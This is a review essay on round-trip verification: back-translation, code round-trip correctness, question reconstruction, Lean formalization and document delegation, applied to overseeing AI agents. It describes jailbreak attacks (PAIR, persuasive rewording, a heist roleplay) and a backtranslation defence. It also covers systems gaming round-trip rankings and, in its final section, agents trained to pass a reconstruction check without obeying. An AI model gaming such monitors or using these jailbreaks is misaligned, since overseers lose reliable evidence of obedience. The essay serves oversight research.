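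- "I have felt downhearted and depressed" came back as "I've felt low and depressed". The German version had used *depressiv*, which suggests the medical condition more than a passing mood. The English word covers both, so the mistake stayed hidden.
- "A club, society or an association" came back as "an association, a collective or a federation". This looked like a mistake but wasn't. Languages divide up such groups differently, and the back-translator had to pick some English word for each.

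The second example has the same structure as the riverbank example. A round trip can't detect a distinction that the original language doesn't make, no matter how carefully people do it.

An alternative to back-translation is to have experts read the translation. Epstein, Osborne and colleagues compared the two methods in *Cross-cultural adaption of the Health Education Impact Questionnaire* (2015). They produced four French versions of an English health questionnaire, using back-translation, an expert committee, both or neither. Fifteen bilingual people compared the versions with the original and ranked those reviewed by the committee best. The researchers concluded that back-translation had a moderate impact, while the committee helped to ensure accurate content.

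They also randomly assigned the four versions to 4,074 people with arthritis, kidney failure or diabetes. The statistical properties of the answers hardly differed between versions. Comparing people's responses, as Brislin recommended, therefore did not reveal differences in quality that bilingual readers could see. The remaining mistakes may have been too small to affect anyone's answers.

Behr and Hanke's slides describe a plan for a similar experiment in German, with a team of translators in place of the committee. In the experiment that followed, back-translation and team review started from the same initial translations of questions from an international social survey. Those translations contained 29 problems, of which 22 remained after back-translation and correction and none remained after the team's review.

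Back-translation caught 7 of 29 problems, a recall of 24%, assuming that it missed every problem that survived. Even if it raised no false alarms, a pass would multiply the odds that a passage contained a mistake by only 0.76. If it also flagged 20% of the sound passages, the multiplier would be 0.95, and a pass would be almost no evidence that a passage was sound. These figures may slightly understate how well back-translation works, since reviewers could have noticed some problems and decided to leave them.

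Most of the problems that back-translation left in did little harm. The researchers tried different versions of 15 questions in a web survey, and only five produced significantly different answers. They could clearly trace just one of those differences to a mistake that back-translation had left in. An overseer can't assume that missed errors will be as harmless with an agent, which can delete a folder because it misread a single verb.

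Like a direct judge, the committee and the team could see both the original and what the translator had made of it.

### Can round trips tell good translation software from bad?

Free online translators made round trips popular with people who knew only one of the two languages. Somers tested whether these users could learn anything from a round trip. He had five free systems translate four texts of about 100 sentences each and then translate the results back, which gave him 20 pairs of translations. He scored each forward translation against a human translation, and each round trip against the original text.

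Somers's main score was BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases that two texts share. The correlation between the forward scores and the round-trip scores was −0.04, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For two of the four texts, the system with the best forward translation came fourth or fifth on the round trip. A second score, also based on shared words, gave a correlation of 0.61, which Somers still considered far too low to be useful.

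He then tested whether a round trip could show which texts were easy to translate. He compared three harder texts with three easy ones: the story of Goldilocks, some Canadian weather forecasts and phrases for tourists. The software translated the easy texts better, but on the round trip all six looked about equally difficult. The correlation was −0.31 for BLEU, though six texts are too few to show that the relationship is negative.

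Somers's explanation was that these systems translated word by word when they couldn't analyse a sentence, which produces a bad translation that is easy to reverse. In one example, a sentence about a Russian court ruling went into garbled German and came back as English that included "the courts it released have has cleans made". The English contained about two thirds of the original words, so it scored a fairly high 0.59 out of 1. The comparer was also at fault here, because a human reader would not have accepted that as a match.

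Somers acknowledged this weakness and said he would like to repeat the work with human ratings. Aiken and Park (2010) used such ratings in *The Efficacy of Round-trip Translation for MT Evaluation*. They chose ten English passages, ranging from a children's story about a toad to a discussion of economic development. A Korean speaker and Google Translate each translated the passages into Korean. Google Translate then translated both versions back into English, and one English speaker rated how easy each result was to understand.

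Ratings of the one-way translations (from the human's Korean) correlated at 0.65 with ratings of the round trips. BLEU scores had no significant relationship with either set of ratings. Aiken and Park concluded that round trips can predict translation quality after all, and that Somers's result was partly due to the measure he used.

They have a point about BLEU, but their experiment doesn't test what an overseer would need. Nobody rated the Korean that Google Translate produced in the forward step of the round trip. Both ratings were of English that Google Translate had made from Korean. Because the two ratings shared a backward step and a source passage, one would expect them to be correlated even if the round trip revealed nothing about the Korean. The rater also judged whether the English was understandable, and a sentence like "The bench is closed" is understandable even when it is a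 mistranslation.

Aiken and Park also ranked 32 languages by how well Google Translate handled them. Rankings from round trips correlated only weakly with rankings from one-way translations. The correlations were about 0.3, neither was statistically significant, and the round-trip and one-way tests used different sentences.

### Systems that copy what they can't translate

In *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2022) later attributed the early failures more specifically to copying. Older software built its translations from a table of phrases learned from translated texts, and it usually left words that weren't in the table unchanged.

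In their example, one system leaves "reclassified" and "Biotech" untranslated in its German output, so both words come back unchanged. A better system correctly translates "Biotech" as "Biotechnologie", which comes back as "Biotechnology". Because that doesn't match the original word, the better system gets the lower round-trip score.

To test the explanation, Zhuo and colleagues trained several versions of the older kind of software and ran each in two ways. In one, the software copied unknown words into the translation. In the other, it dropped them. They then measured how the forward and round-trip BLEU scores were related. The table gives the ordinary (Pearson) correlation and Kendall's τ, which looks only at whether the two scores put the versions in the same order:

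| Direction | Correlation, copying | Correlation, dropping | Kendall's τ, copying | Kendall's τ, dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.11 | 0.20 |
| English to German | −1.00 | 1.00 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| Czech to English | −0.99 | 0.99 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| English to Czech | −0.90 | 0.99 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| French to English | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| English to French | −0.90 | 0.99 | −0.40 | 1.00 |

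When the software copied unknown words, better round-trip scores went with worse translations, so passing the check would have been evidence of a poor translation. When it dropped unknown words, better scores went with better translations, and the correlation was almost perfect.

But each figure rests on only five or six versions of the same program, which differed in how many uncertain phrases had been removed from the table. A version with a smaller table meets more unknown words. If it copies them, its translation gets worse but its round trip gets better. If it drops them, both scores fall, because words missing from the translation can't be recovered on the way back. The experiment shows that copying can reverse the result, but it is weaker evidence about systems that differ in other ways.

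The figures for Kendall's τ are also much weaker. For French to English with copying, the correlation is −1.00 even though the two scores put a pair of versions in the same order slightly more often than not. This can happen when one version scores so differently from the rest that it determines the correlation almost alone. Averaged over the six directions, τ rises from −0.22 with copying to 0.55 without it. Ignoring ties, the round trip therefore put two versions in the right order about 39% of the time with copying and 78% without it.

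Newer translation software, which uses neural networks, copies less. About 9% of the words in its output matched the source exactly, compared with 17% to 21% for older software. Most of the words it copied were names that are the same in both languages.

A developer who knows that a round trip will decide the ranking could also copy on purpose. Zhuo and colleagues simulated this in four language directions by entering copying systems in a mock competition against three to five systems that did not copy. With two copying systems entered, an ordinary round trip never ranked both in the bottom two places. Its predicted scores correlated negatively with real quality, between −0.30 and −0.40.

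Their solution was to have every system back-translate every other system's output. If F*ᵢ* is a forward system, B*ⱼ* is one of M backward systems, and *f* estimates quality from the round trip of a text *x*, the score of system *i* is the average

S*ᵢ* = (1/M) Σ*ⱼ* f(B*ⱼ*(F*ᵢ*(x)))

The cross-check identified the copying systems every time and raised the correlation with real quality to between 0.92 and 0.98. It presumably works because other systems handle strange words differently from the one that left them there. With no copying systems, the cross-check improved the ranking of three or four systems but made the ranking of five slightly worse.

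Using several back-translators doesn't help if they all make the same repair. Any competent one would translate "Die Bank ist geschossen" as "The bank is closed". A 2006 study by van Zaanen and Zwarts, quoted by Aiken and Park, combined several translation systems and found that the round trip still couldn't measure quality.

### Comparing meaning instead of wording

A comparer that counts shared words reports a false error whenever a good translation comes back in different words. In *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, Moon, Cho and Park (2020) give the example of "We know it won't change students' behaviour instantly", which was translated into German and came back as "We know that it will not change student behavior immediately". Nothing important changed, but a version of BLEU ranked this round trip 1,947th out of 1,997.

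Moon and colleagues replaced BLEU with two measures that compare numerical representations of the texts' meaning. The same sentence then ranked 1,001st on one and 1,033rd on the other. That is still only the middle of the list, but the sentence would probably pass, because few overseers would set a threshold that failed half of all translations.

The new measures also improved the ranking of translation systems. The table shows how well round-trip scores matched human ratings of 22 English-to-German systems, depending on which back-translator Moon and colleagues used:

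| Back-translator | BLEU | SBERT (meaning) | BERTScore (meaning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Google | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Their own system, fully trained | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Their own system, early in training | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

A poor back-translator made BLEU much less reliable, because it returned even good translations in a different word order. SBERT, which compares meaning, was affected much less. Comparing meaning therefore removes many of the false alarms caused by poor back-translation, but it can't help when the back-translator gets the meaning wrong, as with the bench.

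A comparer also needs to detect when similarly worded sentences differ in meaning. Moon and colleagues tested this on pairs of sentences that share nearly all their words. In one pair, the first sentence says that Southport Tower is the first new tower at the southern end of the Macleod Trail, and the second swaps the two names. In another, the second only reorders a list of spa towns. BLEU scored the two pairs as about equally similar, ranking them 2,942nd and 2,510th out of 8,000, while BERTScore ranked the pair with swapped names 7,505th and the pair with the reordered list 533rd.

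These were chosen examples, and the overall improvement was smaller. On a scale where 1 is perfect, BERTScore scored 0.72 at recognising paraphrases in the set that contained the towers, compared with 0.64 for BLEU. An overseer would still want a comparison method that reliably distinguishes "on" from "off". Current language models are probably much better at this than the 2019 methods that Moon and colleagues used.

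Comparing meaning does not detect sentences that were copied instead of translated. In *Quality Estimation Using Round-Trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings*, Crone, Power and Weldon (2020) used Google Translate to turn 7,000 German translations back into English. When the forward system had left a sentence in English, the back-translation was identical to the original and got a perfect score by any measure. This happened mostly with sentences full of names and titles. Human raters disagreed widely about whether leaving those sentences in English was a mistake.

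Back-translation can hide grammatical errors too. If a German translation gives a noun the wrong gender, the English back-translation may not show the error, because English nouns don't have genders. A survey translator would mind losing this kind of detail, but an agent's overseer may not.

### From averages to single sentences

An overseer wants to know whether a particular run went wrong. Most of the encouraging results for translation are averages over hundreds of sentences, and the results for individual sentences are much worse.

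Moon and colleagues' results show the clearest contrast between scoring whole systems and scoring individual translations. With Google as the back-translator, BERTScore's correlation with human ratings was 0.95 across the 22 English-to-German systems. When the task was to pick the better of two translations of the same sentence, the round trip scored 0.19 on a scale like Kendall's τ, which means it was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Its average accuracy was about 63% for translations from English into eight languages and about 56% for translations into English from seven.

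Round trips were also less reliable when all the systems were good. As Moon and colleagues removed the weaker systems from the comparison, the correlations generally fell towards zero or became negative, although English to German held up better than most language pairs. Telling good translations from terrible ones is easier than finding the flaw in a mostly correct one.

Crone and colleagues had even less success with single sentences. Their four meaning-based measures correlated with human ratings at 0.07 to 0.11, hardly better than BLEU's 0.05. In a quick test on English-to-Chinese translation, one of the measures reached 0.25.

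Some of the disagreement between round-trip scores and human ratings comes from faulty ratings. In one case, the original was about religious beliefs before 1890, and the German translation said only that "Wakan Tanka" is a "Wakan Tanka Wakan Tanka". The raters gave this 87 out of 100. Its round-trip score was very low, which was surely right. In another case, the original said a wrestler "vacated" a title, and the round trip changed this to "left". The raters gave that translation 12.7 out of 100, for reasons that Crone and colleagues couldn't see.

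They also describe what they consider a false alarm, involving a sentence about monkeys, tigers and leopards that mixed English and Chinese. The forward system left several of the English words untranslated and replaced the Chinese with an unrelated German phrase about what to expect when searching for certain criteria. The round trip came back entirely in English and scored badly against the mixed original. The raters gave the translation 81 out of 100, but its faults are obvious on reading it.

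Zhuo and colleagues' results for neural systems follow the same pattern. They trained a simple formula to predict a system's forward score from two round trips, one starting in each language:

forward score ≈ w₁ × (source → target → source) + w₂ × (target → source → target) + c

They fitted the weights and the constant to one system's scores on 380 language pairs. On new text, the resulting predictions for that system were off by an average of 1.8 BLEU points, on a scale of 0 to 100, and correlated at 0.94 with the real scores. For two systems not used in the fitting, the average errors were 3.9 and 4.1 points, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93. Some of this success probably comes from the range of languages, since a system that is bad at Khmer and good at French will score that way on almost any test.

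In a harder test, Zhuo and colleagues ranked five systems on news articles in ten language directions. Round trips that began in the source language gave an average correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.86 for those that began in the target language and 0.87 for both together. The researchers attribute the difference to which step comes last. If English-to-German is the step under test, a round trip that starts in German ends with that step, whereas one that starts in English ends with German-to-English translation.

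Checking an agent by reconstruction has the weaker form, because it starts with the request and ends with the reconstructor's words. The reverse check would infer an instruction from a recorded run, give it to the agent and compare the two runs. That might show how reliable the agent is in general, but not whether it obeyed on a particular occasion.

Zhuo and colleagues found that, for single sentences, the combined round-trip measures had a correlation with human ratings of 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.44 for English to German. COMET-QE, a model trained to rate a translation by reading it alongside the original, had correlations of 0.47 and 0.64. Adding the round-trip measures raised these to 0.48 and 0.67, so the measures gave a little information that COMET-QE had missed but were a poor replacement for it.

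### When the back-translator knows too much

Repair is the hardest of the four failures to measure because it leaves no trace in the text the comparer sees. Moon and colleagues suspected repair when they noticed that two back-translators of similar quality gave slightly different results. The one that did worse had been trained on the same collection of news as many of the systems it was checking, and its scores varied less between good and bad translations.

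They explained that such a back-translator might turn a faulty translation into something close to the original. For example, if the forward system shortens "Kim Jong Un" to "Kim", a back-translator trained on a lot of news may restore the full name. It then relies on its prior about which Kim appears in the news, rather than on the translation, much as the people who wrote "book the cheapest truck" relied on their priors.

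Such a guess will usually be right when the original was ordinary, so the check will pass the translation even if it is bad. If the article was about a different Kim, the same guess produces a false alarm.

Survey researchers try to prevent repair through their instructions to back-translators. Under Behr and Hanke's plan, back-translators were to write a "documentary translation", which records what the text says without improving it. For "Die Bank ist geschossen", that would mean writing "The bank is shot" and leaving the comparer to assess the problem. To do this, a human translator has to resist the professional habit of producing something that makes sense.

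The newest systems in these tests date from 2022, before language models were widely used for translation. A current model would have a larger vocabulary, so it would leave fewer words untranslated, and it would seldom choose the wrong sense of an ambiguous word, such as "bench" instead of "bank". But it would also be very good at inferring what a faulty sentence was supposed to mean. Hidden errors have therefore probably become more common relative to false alarms, unless the model follows an instruction not to improve the text.

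## Do round trips through code and through answers catch mistakes?

A program is more like an agent's actions than a translation is, because a program does something when it runs. Researchers can compare two programs by running them on the same inputs, without deciding whether two texts mean the same thing. They can also put mistakes into programs on purpose and count how often a round trip catches them.

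### Describing code and writing it again

*Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, 2024) starts with working code. A model describes a piece of the code in at most 128 characters. The researchers then replace that piece with the description, and the same model writes new code from it. The round trip succeeds if the program still passes its tests. The model writes three descriptions of each piece, and the piece's *round-trip correctness* is the share of them that lead to working code.

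Across seven models, this score had a correlation of 0.96 with the ordinary score on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The correlation was also 0.96 on a set of data-science problems. As with translation systems, though, a score that ranks models well on average may be poor evidence of whether any one program is correct.

A model can also pass without a useful description, because the surrounding code often makes it obvious what is missing. To measure this, Allamanis and colleagues replaced the description with "TODO: Implement." The difference between the two scores is the *lift*. The last column below is the round-trip score minus the lift:

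| Model | Problems solved in the ordinary test | Code rewritten from the model's own description | Code rewritten with no description |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5% | 8.3% | 8.5% |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4% | 18.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemini v1 Pro | 63.4% | 34.8% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 75.6% | 40.2% | 9.8% |

Gemini Nano 2 did almost as well without its descriptions as with them, so most of its passes are not evidence that the descriptions were good. An overseer could measure a lift too, by asking the reconstructor to guess the instruction from the agent's first screen alone. If that guess agrees with the request in half of all runs, many of the check's passes come from the reconstructor's prior rather than the agent's actions.

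Even the best model failed on about 60% of the programs, all of which were correct to begin with. A failure can come from a bad description or from bad rewriting, and the score doesn't separate them.

Vague descriptions sometimes pass by luck. In one example, a few lines of code read the oldest item in a list, but Gemini Pro described this step as "discard the oldest element". The code rewritten from that description removed the item, which the original didn't do. It still passed because that list drops its oldest item automatically.

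Another example is closer to an overseer's problem. Gemini Pro had to describe a change that a programmer had made after a reviewer's comment. The reviewer had asked for a check that a program called JMeter had finished, but the recorded change replaced the word "localhost" with a numerical address. All three of Gemini Pro's descriptions mentioned the address, and each one, when turned back into code, reproduced the recorded change exactly. Anyone comparing those descriptions with the reviewer's comment would have correctly flagged a mismatch.

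### Choosing the program that best explains the request

A model can use the backward step without writing out a reconstructed instruction at all. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Coder Reviewer Reranking for Code Generation*, had models write 25 programs for each instruction and then pick one. The usual method is to pick the program *y* that the model finds most probable given the instruction *x*. They added the probability of the instruction given the program:

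score(y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x | y)

The first term is the *coder* and the second the *reviewer*. To calculate the reviewer term, the model is given the program and assigns a probability to each word of the real instruction. This resembles the first version of InferAct, in which the real request only had to be plausible.

By Bayes' rule, log p(x | y) equals log p(y | x) − log p(y) + log p(x). The last term is the same for every candidate, so the reviewer should favour a program that is much more probable under this instruction than in general. An empty function is fairly probable under any instruction, so it gets a low mark.

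Adding the reviewer helped in 43 of 48 combinations of model and task. With it, Codex, OpenAI's code model at the time, solved 56.7% of HumanEval problems, up from 45.1%. But averaging the coder's score over the length of the program gave 60.2% without the reviewer, and 62.5% with it. On Spider, a test of turning questions into database queries, the scores of the largest model from each of three families changed by +0.4, +2.6 and −2.0 points. These models are long out of date, but the method's failures are still instructive.

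Zhang and colleagues added three useless programs to the candidates. One contained only a "return" statement, one printed the numbers from 1 to 50, and one contained only a comment repeating the instruction. The coder's score favored the empty program, and averaging that score over length favored the repetitive one. The reviewer's score favored the copied comment because an instruction is easy to recover from a copy of itself, just as untranslated words survive a round trip through German. The combined score was less prone to these errors because a program has to score well with both the coder and the reviewer.

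Before ranking the candidates, they threw out empty and highly repetitive programs, deleted comments and printed messages, and gave every function a standard name. Without this cleaning, the reviewer alone picked a correct program 55.8% of the time on one set of Python problems, which was worse than picking at random (58.1%). With the cleaning, the reviewer scored 59.5% and random choice 58.8%.

The deletion script "archive_old_invoices" is a function with a misleading name. An overseer who already removes the agent's commentary could also give scripts neutral names, as long as the reconstructor can see what the scripts do.

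### Checking code, description and specification against one another

Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Clover*, measured both kinds of error directly. Their check needs three versions of the same thing: a program, an English description, and a formal specification, which states in logic what the program requires and guarantees. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the specification says that the result is in the list and that nothing in the list is larger. The programs are written in Dafny, a language with a tool that can prove whether a program meets its specification.

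Clover runs six tests, and a program must pass all of them. In one, Dafny checks the program against its specification. In each of the other five, GPT-4 generates a new program, specification or description from one of the other two, and Clover compares the result with the original. It compares programs by running them on five inputs, compares specifications by checking whether Dafny can prove them equivalent, and has GPT-4 compare descriptions.

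The researchers wrote 60 textbook programs and made four faulty variants of each. In one variant, the description is right, but the program does something else and has a specification to match. This is the overseer's situation, with the description as the request. In another, only the description is wrong. The table gives the errors of three of the tests when each had one attempt:

| Test | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs missed | Wrong descriptions missed |
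|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the program, compare the descriptions | 2 of 60 | 17 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Write a program from the description, compare outputs | 11 of 60 | 2 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| Write a specification from the description, prove equivalence | 9 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| All six tests together | 15 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The test in the first row is a small version of the reconstruction check, and it missed 28% of the wrong programs. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the comparison step. GPT-4, which compared the descriptions, often failed to detect omissions or additions unless the two descriptions contradicted each other.

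Flags from the comparison of descriptions were still very informative. A flag multiplied the odds that the program was wrong by about 21, and a pass multiplied them by 0.29. For the comparison of outputs, the multipliers were about 5 and 0.04. If 5% of programs were wrong in this way, 1.5% of those that passed the comparison of descriptions would be wrong, compared with 0.2% of those that passed the comparison of outputs. An overseer who wants to trust a pass would compare outputs, and one who wants few false alarms would compare descriptions.

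Running the code was less useful when the description was at fault. Comparing outputs missed 35% of those cases, probably because GPT-4 wrote the ordinary program even when the description was too loose. This is the same repair problem that occurs in translation, and comparing the outputs more carefully would not solve it.

Combining the tests worked better than using any single one. Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs, or 52 when each test was allowed ten attempts, and accepted none of the 240 faulty variants in either case. The tests seem to have caught different mistakes. With ten attempts each, five tests individually missed between 28% and 93% of the 60 variants that had both a weakened specification and a weakened description. If their misses had been independent, about four of those variants would have passed all five tests, but Clover accepted none.

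Zero misses in 240 is compatible with a true miss rate of about 1%, and people had invented these mistakes for the test. Two other results involve more natural mistakes. GPT-4 tried 20 times to write each of the 60 programs and its specification from the description, and got at least one version right for 41 of them. Clover accepted a correct version for 39 of those 41 and never accepted a wrong one. Sun and colleagues also ran Clover on 33 programs that other researchers had translated from Python. It rejected nine, six of which were faulty, and every program it accepted was correct.

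Most of the false alarms came from GPT-4 writing invalid Dafny, which current models should do much less often. Clover's other requirement is harder to meet: the description must determine exactly one correct output for every input, so that two programs written independently from it behave identically. Hardly any request to an agent is that precise, as the vanity bench shows.

### Rebuilding the question from the answer

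An answer to a factual question can't be run like code, so the check has to compare the reconstructed question with the original. *InterrogateLLM* (Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of round trip to detect answers that a model had made up. For example, a model might be asked which actors were in the 1995 film *Jumanji*. If it invents a cast, that answer shouldn't lead back to a question about *Jumanji*. The check shows a model some examples with the answer before the question, then the new answer, and has it write the question five times, with more randomness each time. It flags the answer if the five questions differ too much on average from the original, as measured by numerical representations of their meaning.

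The tests covered film casts, book authors and dates, and capital cities, with answers from GPT-3 and two versions of Llama 2. Yehuda and colleagues report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of invented answers that a check flags and the share of sound answers that it passes. On films and books, the best version of their check scored between 67% and 81%, depending on which model had answered. SelfCheckGPT, a rival method that asks the same question repeatedly and looks for disagreement, scored between 63% and 71%. It often failed because the model repeated the same mistake every time.

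The two error rates behind these averages are not reported separately. If the best result came from flagging 81% of invented answers and passing 81% of the others, a flag would multiply the odds that an answer was invented by 4.3. That was enough to make flags reliable in that test, where 87% of answers counted as invented. If only 5% of answers were invented, 19% of flags would be right.

The labels were also a slightly imprecise measure of invention. An answer about a film counted as invented if fewer than 80% of the names across its cast list and the true one appeared in both. An answer that named only seven of ten actors, all correctly, therefore counted as invented, while one that named all ten and added a false name counted as sound.

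Yehuda and colleagues describe that last case as one of three weaknesses. If an answer lists one false actor among the real ones, the check still recovers the right film and passes the answer. Similarly, an agent that archives 300 invoices and deletes one could pass, because the summary of the run is still "archive last year's invoices".

Their second weakness is that many questions can have the same answer, which causes false alarms. The third is that a model may make the same mistake in both directions. If it wrongly associates an actor with a film, it will list the actor when asked about the film and name the film when given the actor. Using other models to rebuild the questions helped. For the smaller Llama 2's answers about films, the check scored 0.82 when the same model rebuilt the questions and 0.87 when three models did, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

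### Inferring a harmful request from a reply

In a *jailbreak*, someone disguises a harmful request so that a model trained to refuse it answers anyway. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, used reconstruction to remove the disguise. Their defence works like this:

1. The model answers the prompt. If it refuses, the process ends there.
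2. A second model sees only the answer and guesses the request behind it. If several requests are possible, its instructions are to give the most harmful one.
3. The defence checks how probable the answer is under the guessed request. If the fit is poor, it ignores the guess and returns the answer.
4. Otherwise the first model receives the guessed request as a new prompt. If it refuses this, the user gets a refusal too. If not, the user gets the original answer.

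In one example, a long prompt cast the model as a criminal mastermind planning "the heist of the century". The second model inferred the instruction "Steal from a high-value target" from the resulting plan, and GPT-3.5 immediately refused that instruction.

No comparer decides whether two texts agree. The defence finds out whether the guessed request is harmful by giving it to the model and watching what happens. This worked better than asking GPT-3.5 directly whether its own answer was harmful. The table shows how often it avoided fully complying with harmful requests:

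| Attack on GPT-3.5 | No defence | Asking directly | Reconstructing the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (a model rewrites the prompt until it works) | 36% | 66% | 88% |
| PAIR, run against the defended model | 36% | 46% | 76% |
| PAP (persuasive rewording) | 8% | 30% | 70% |

The first two rows are based on 50 requests and a lenient standard, under which the defence succeeded unless a judge gave the answer the maximum score for harm. With Vicuna, a weaker open model, the defence stopped 94% of PAIR attacks, but only 56% when the attacker could practise against the defence. Wang and colleagues add that the defence depends on the model refusing plainly worded harmful requests, and that answers in code could get past it.

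They had GPT-4 rate answers to 80 harmless prompts from 1 to 10, but did not measure false refusals directly. With the defence, the average rating fell from 8.71 to 8.60 for GPT-3.5 and from 6.80 to 6.34 for Vicuna. If every lost point came from refusals that scored 1, the defence wrongly refused about 1% of prompts with GPT-3.5 and 8% with Vicuna. Without the test of fit in step 3, Vicuna's figure would be about 12%.

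Harmless prompts that look dangerous would probably cause more mistakes. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested other defences on XSTest, a set of such prompts. Two defences that refused fewer than 1% of ordinary tasks raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points, and a classifier that read the model's responses had a similar problem. A reconstructor instructed to pick the most harmful reading seems especially likely to mistake these prompts for harmful ones.

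The defence works largely because the reconstructor never sees the prompt, which contains the attacker's words. An agent's overseer doesn't have that advantage, because the reconstructor has to read the trajectory, including any planted instructions.

### Formal mathematics

Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The computer can't check whether the theorem is the one somebody wanted proved, so mathematicians who use models to translate theorems into Lean need another way to check that the model did what they asked, just as an AI agent's overseer does.

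In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) audited an agent that had translated a textbook into Lean. One model saw only the Lean statement and wrote it out in English, and a model from another developer compared the English version with the textbook. The researchers' rule is close to one-way coverage, but the translation must also be similar in meaning to the textbook's claim, because in logic any statement implies one already known to be true.

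A common fault was to translate only part of a statement. The textbook makes one claim about tables of numbers of any size *n*, but the agent proved it only for *n* = 1 to 7, each separately. Lean accepted all seven proofs. In other cases, the agent added assumptions that the textbook doesn't make. Two experts rechecked 20 verdicts of a direct judge that used the same rule, and agreed with all ten passes and eight of the ten flags. Both false alarms arose because the judge didn't account for the conventions of Lean's library.

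Repair is a serious problem here too. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates each step of a student's proof into Lean. Experts found that it failed to keep the student's meaning in 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, the student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean rejected the translated step, and the system revised it until Lean accepted it, which removed the mistake.

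The model had instructions to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong, much like the instruction survey researchers rely on to stop back-translators from repairing a text. In these cases, the instructions didn't stop the model from making repairs. The system could finish its job only by producing something that compiled.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) describes a user who gave ChatGPT-6 a wrong proof of a true theorem and asked for the same argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a correct proof that used a different argument. Lean accepted it, but the user learned nothing about the original proof.

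A back-translator can make the same kind of repair. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) considers the theorem that a continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches a maximum. If a translator swaps two phrases, the Lean version becomes the claim that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as high. This is trivially true, since the second point can be the same as the first. A back-translator that recognises the famous theorem might well write that down instead.

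*FaithformBench* (2026) gives translators both true and false statements and checks whether each keeps its truth value in Lean. Lean can often show that a translated statement is false by finding a counterexample. A translator that corrects false statements as it translates them would pass a test made only of true statements but fail this one. For the same reason, an overseer's test set needs runs in which the agent disobeyed.

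As translators improve, a larger share of their checkers' flags are false alarms because of the base-rate problem. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had two models from different families judge Lean statements directly against the original wording. For one agent, about 81% of the gap between statements that compiled and statements that both judges accepted came from real errors. For two systems that seem to have made fewer mistakes, only 4 of 54 rejections were correct.

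### Documents edited and restored

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) applies round trips to office work. A model might have to split an accounting ledger into one file for each type of expense, then merge the files back in date order in a new session. If it did both jobs perfectly, the ledger would be unchanged. The researchers chained ten of these round trips, testing 19 models on documents from 52 professions.

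After one round trip, the three best models still had 94% to 97% of the content right. After ten, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 81%, Claude 4.6 Opus 73% and GPT 5.4 72%. About 80% of the damage across all models came from occasional large failures that each lowered the score by at least ten points. GPT-4o, which is 16 months older than GPT 5.4, ended with 15%, so models released since the spring have probably improved again.

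Laban and colleagues wrote a separate program for each profession to compare documents. The recipe program treats 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter as the same, but heavily penalises a change from 200 g to 800 g. General similarity measures, including GPT 5.4 as a judge, accounted for at most 25% of the variation in the programs' scores. Recent models therefore don't necessarily compare texts well, although two long documents are harder to compare than two one-sentence instructions.

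A low score is good evidence that something went wrong, but it doesn't show which step failed. A model can also get a high score without doing the work, because if it never edits the ledger, it returns it unchanged. The researchers therefore had to check separately that the models had attempted the edits.

### Why some of these checks worked better

A pass was most trustworthy when the comparison didn't depend on a model's judgment of two texts. Clover's proof of equivalence caught every wrong program, while GPT-4's comparison of descriptions missed more than a quarter of them.

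Running the result isn't enough to catch mistakes, however, because a result that was repaired along the way also passes the test. Gemini Nano 2's code passed its tests without a useful description, and *LeanSide* corrected its students because Lean accepts only valid statements. Clover caught such cases because it had a third version to compare with, so a mistake had to pass several different comparisons.

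The third view also has to be independent of the other two. Meek and colleagues used models from different developers for this reason. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026) covers choosing between programs that describe computer chips. It keeps the results of running a program separate from a model's judgement of it until the final ranking. In its experiments, making the judgement depend on the results hurt performance.

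For an agent, the third view could be a list of conditions that a separate model writes from the request before the run starts. For the invoices, these might be that every file from last year is in the archive and that no file has disappeared. A short program can test both. The script name "archive_old_invoices" might lead to a wrong reconstruction, but the program would still detect the missing files. The conditions would not help if the model that wrote them had also interpreted "archive" as "delete", and nobody could write such a list for a request like "find me a nice bench".

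## What happens when a system is trained to pass a round-trip test?

An overseer can use reconstruction either to inspect an agent or to train it. In inspection, the overseer sends a run to a person when T′ and T* disagree, and the agent stays the same. In training, the developer rewards the agent when T′ and T* agree, which changes the agent so that they agree more often. The agent can earn this reward by obeying the request, or by doing anything else that leads the reconstructor to infer the request.

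In the invoice checker example, 5% of runs are disobedient, and T′ agrees with T* in 80% of obedient runs and 30% of disobedient ones, so 77.5% of runs pass. If training raises the pass rate to 95%, we can't tell from that rate alone whether the agent has become more obedient. It may have stopped disobeying and started acting in ways that are easier to interpret. Or it may disobey as often as before, with T′ now agreeing with T* in 95% of both kinds of run. In that case, recall would have fallen from 70% to 5%, and a pass would no longer be evidence of obedience.

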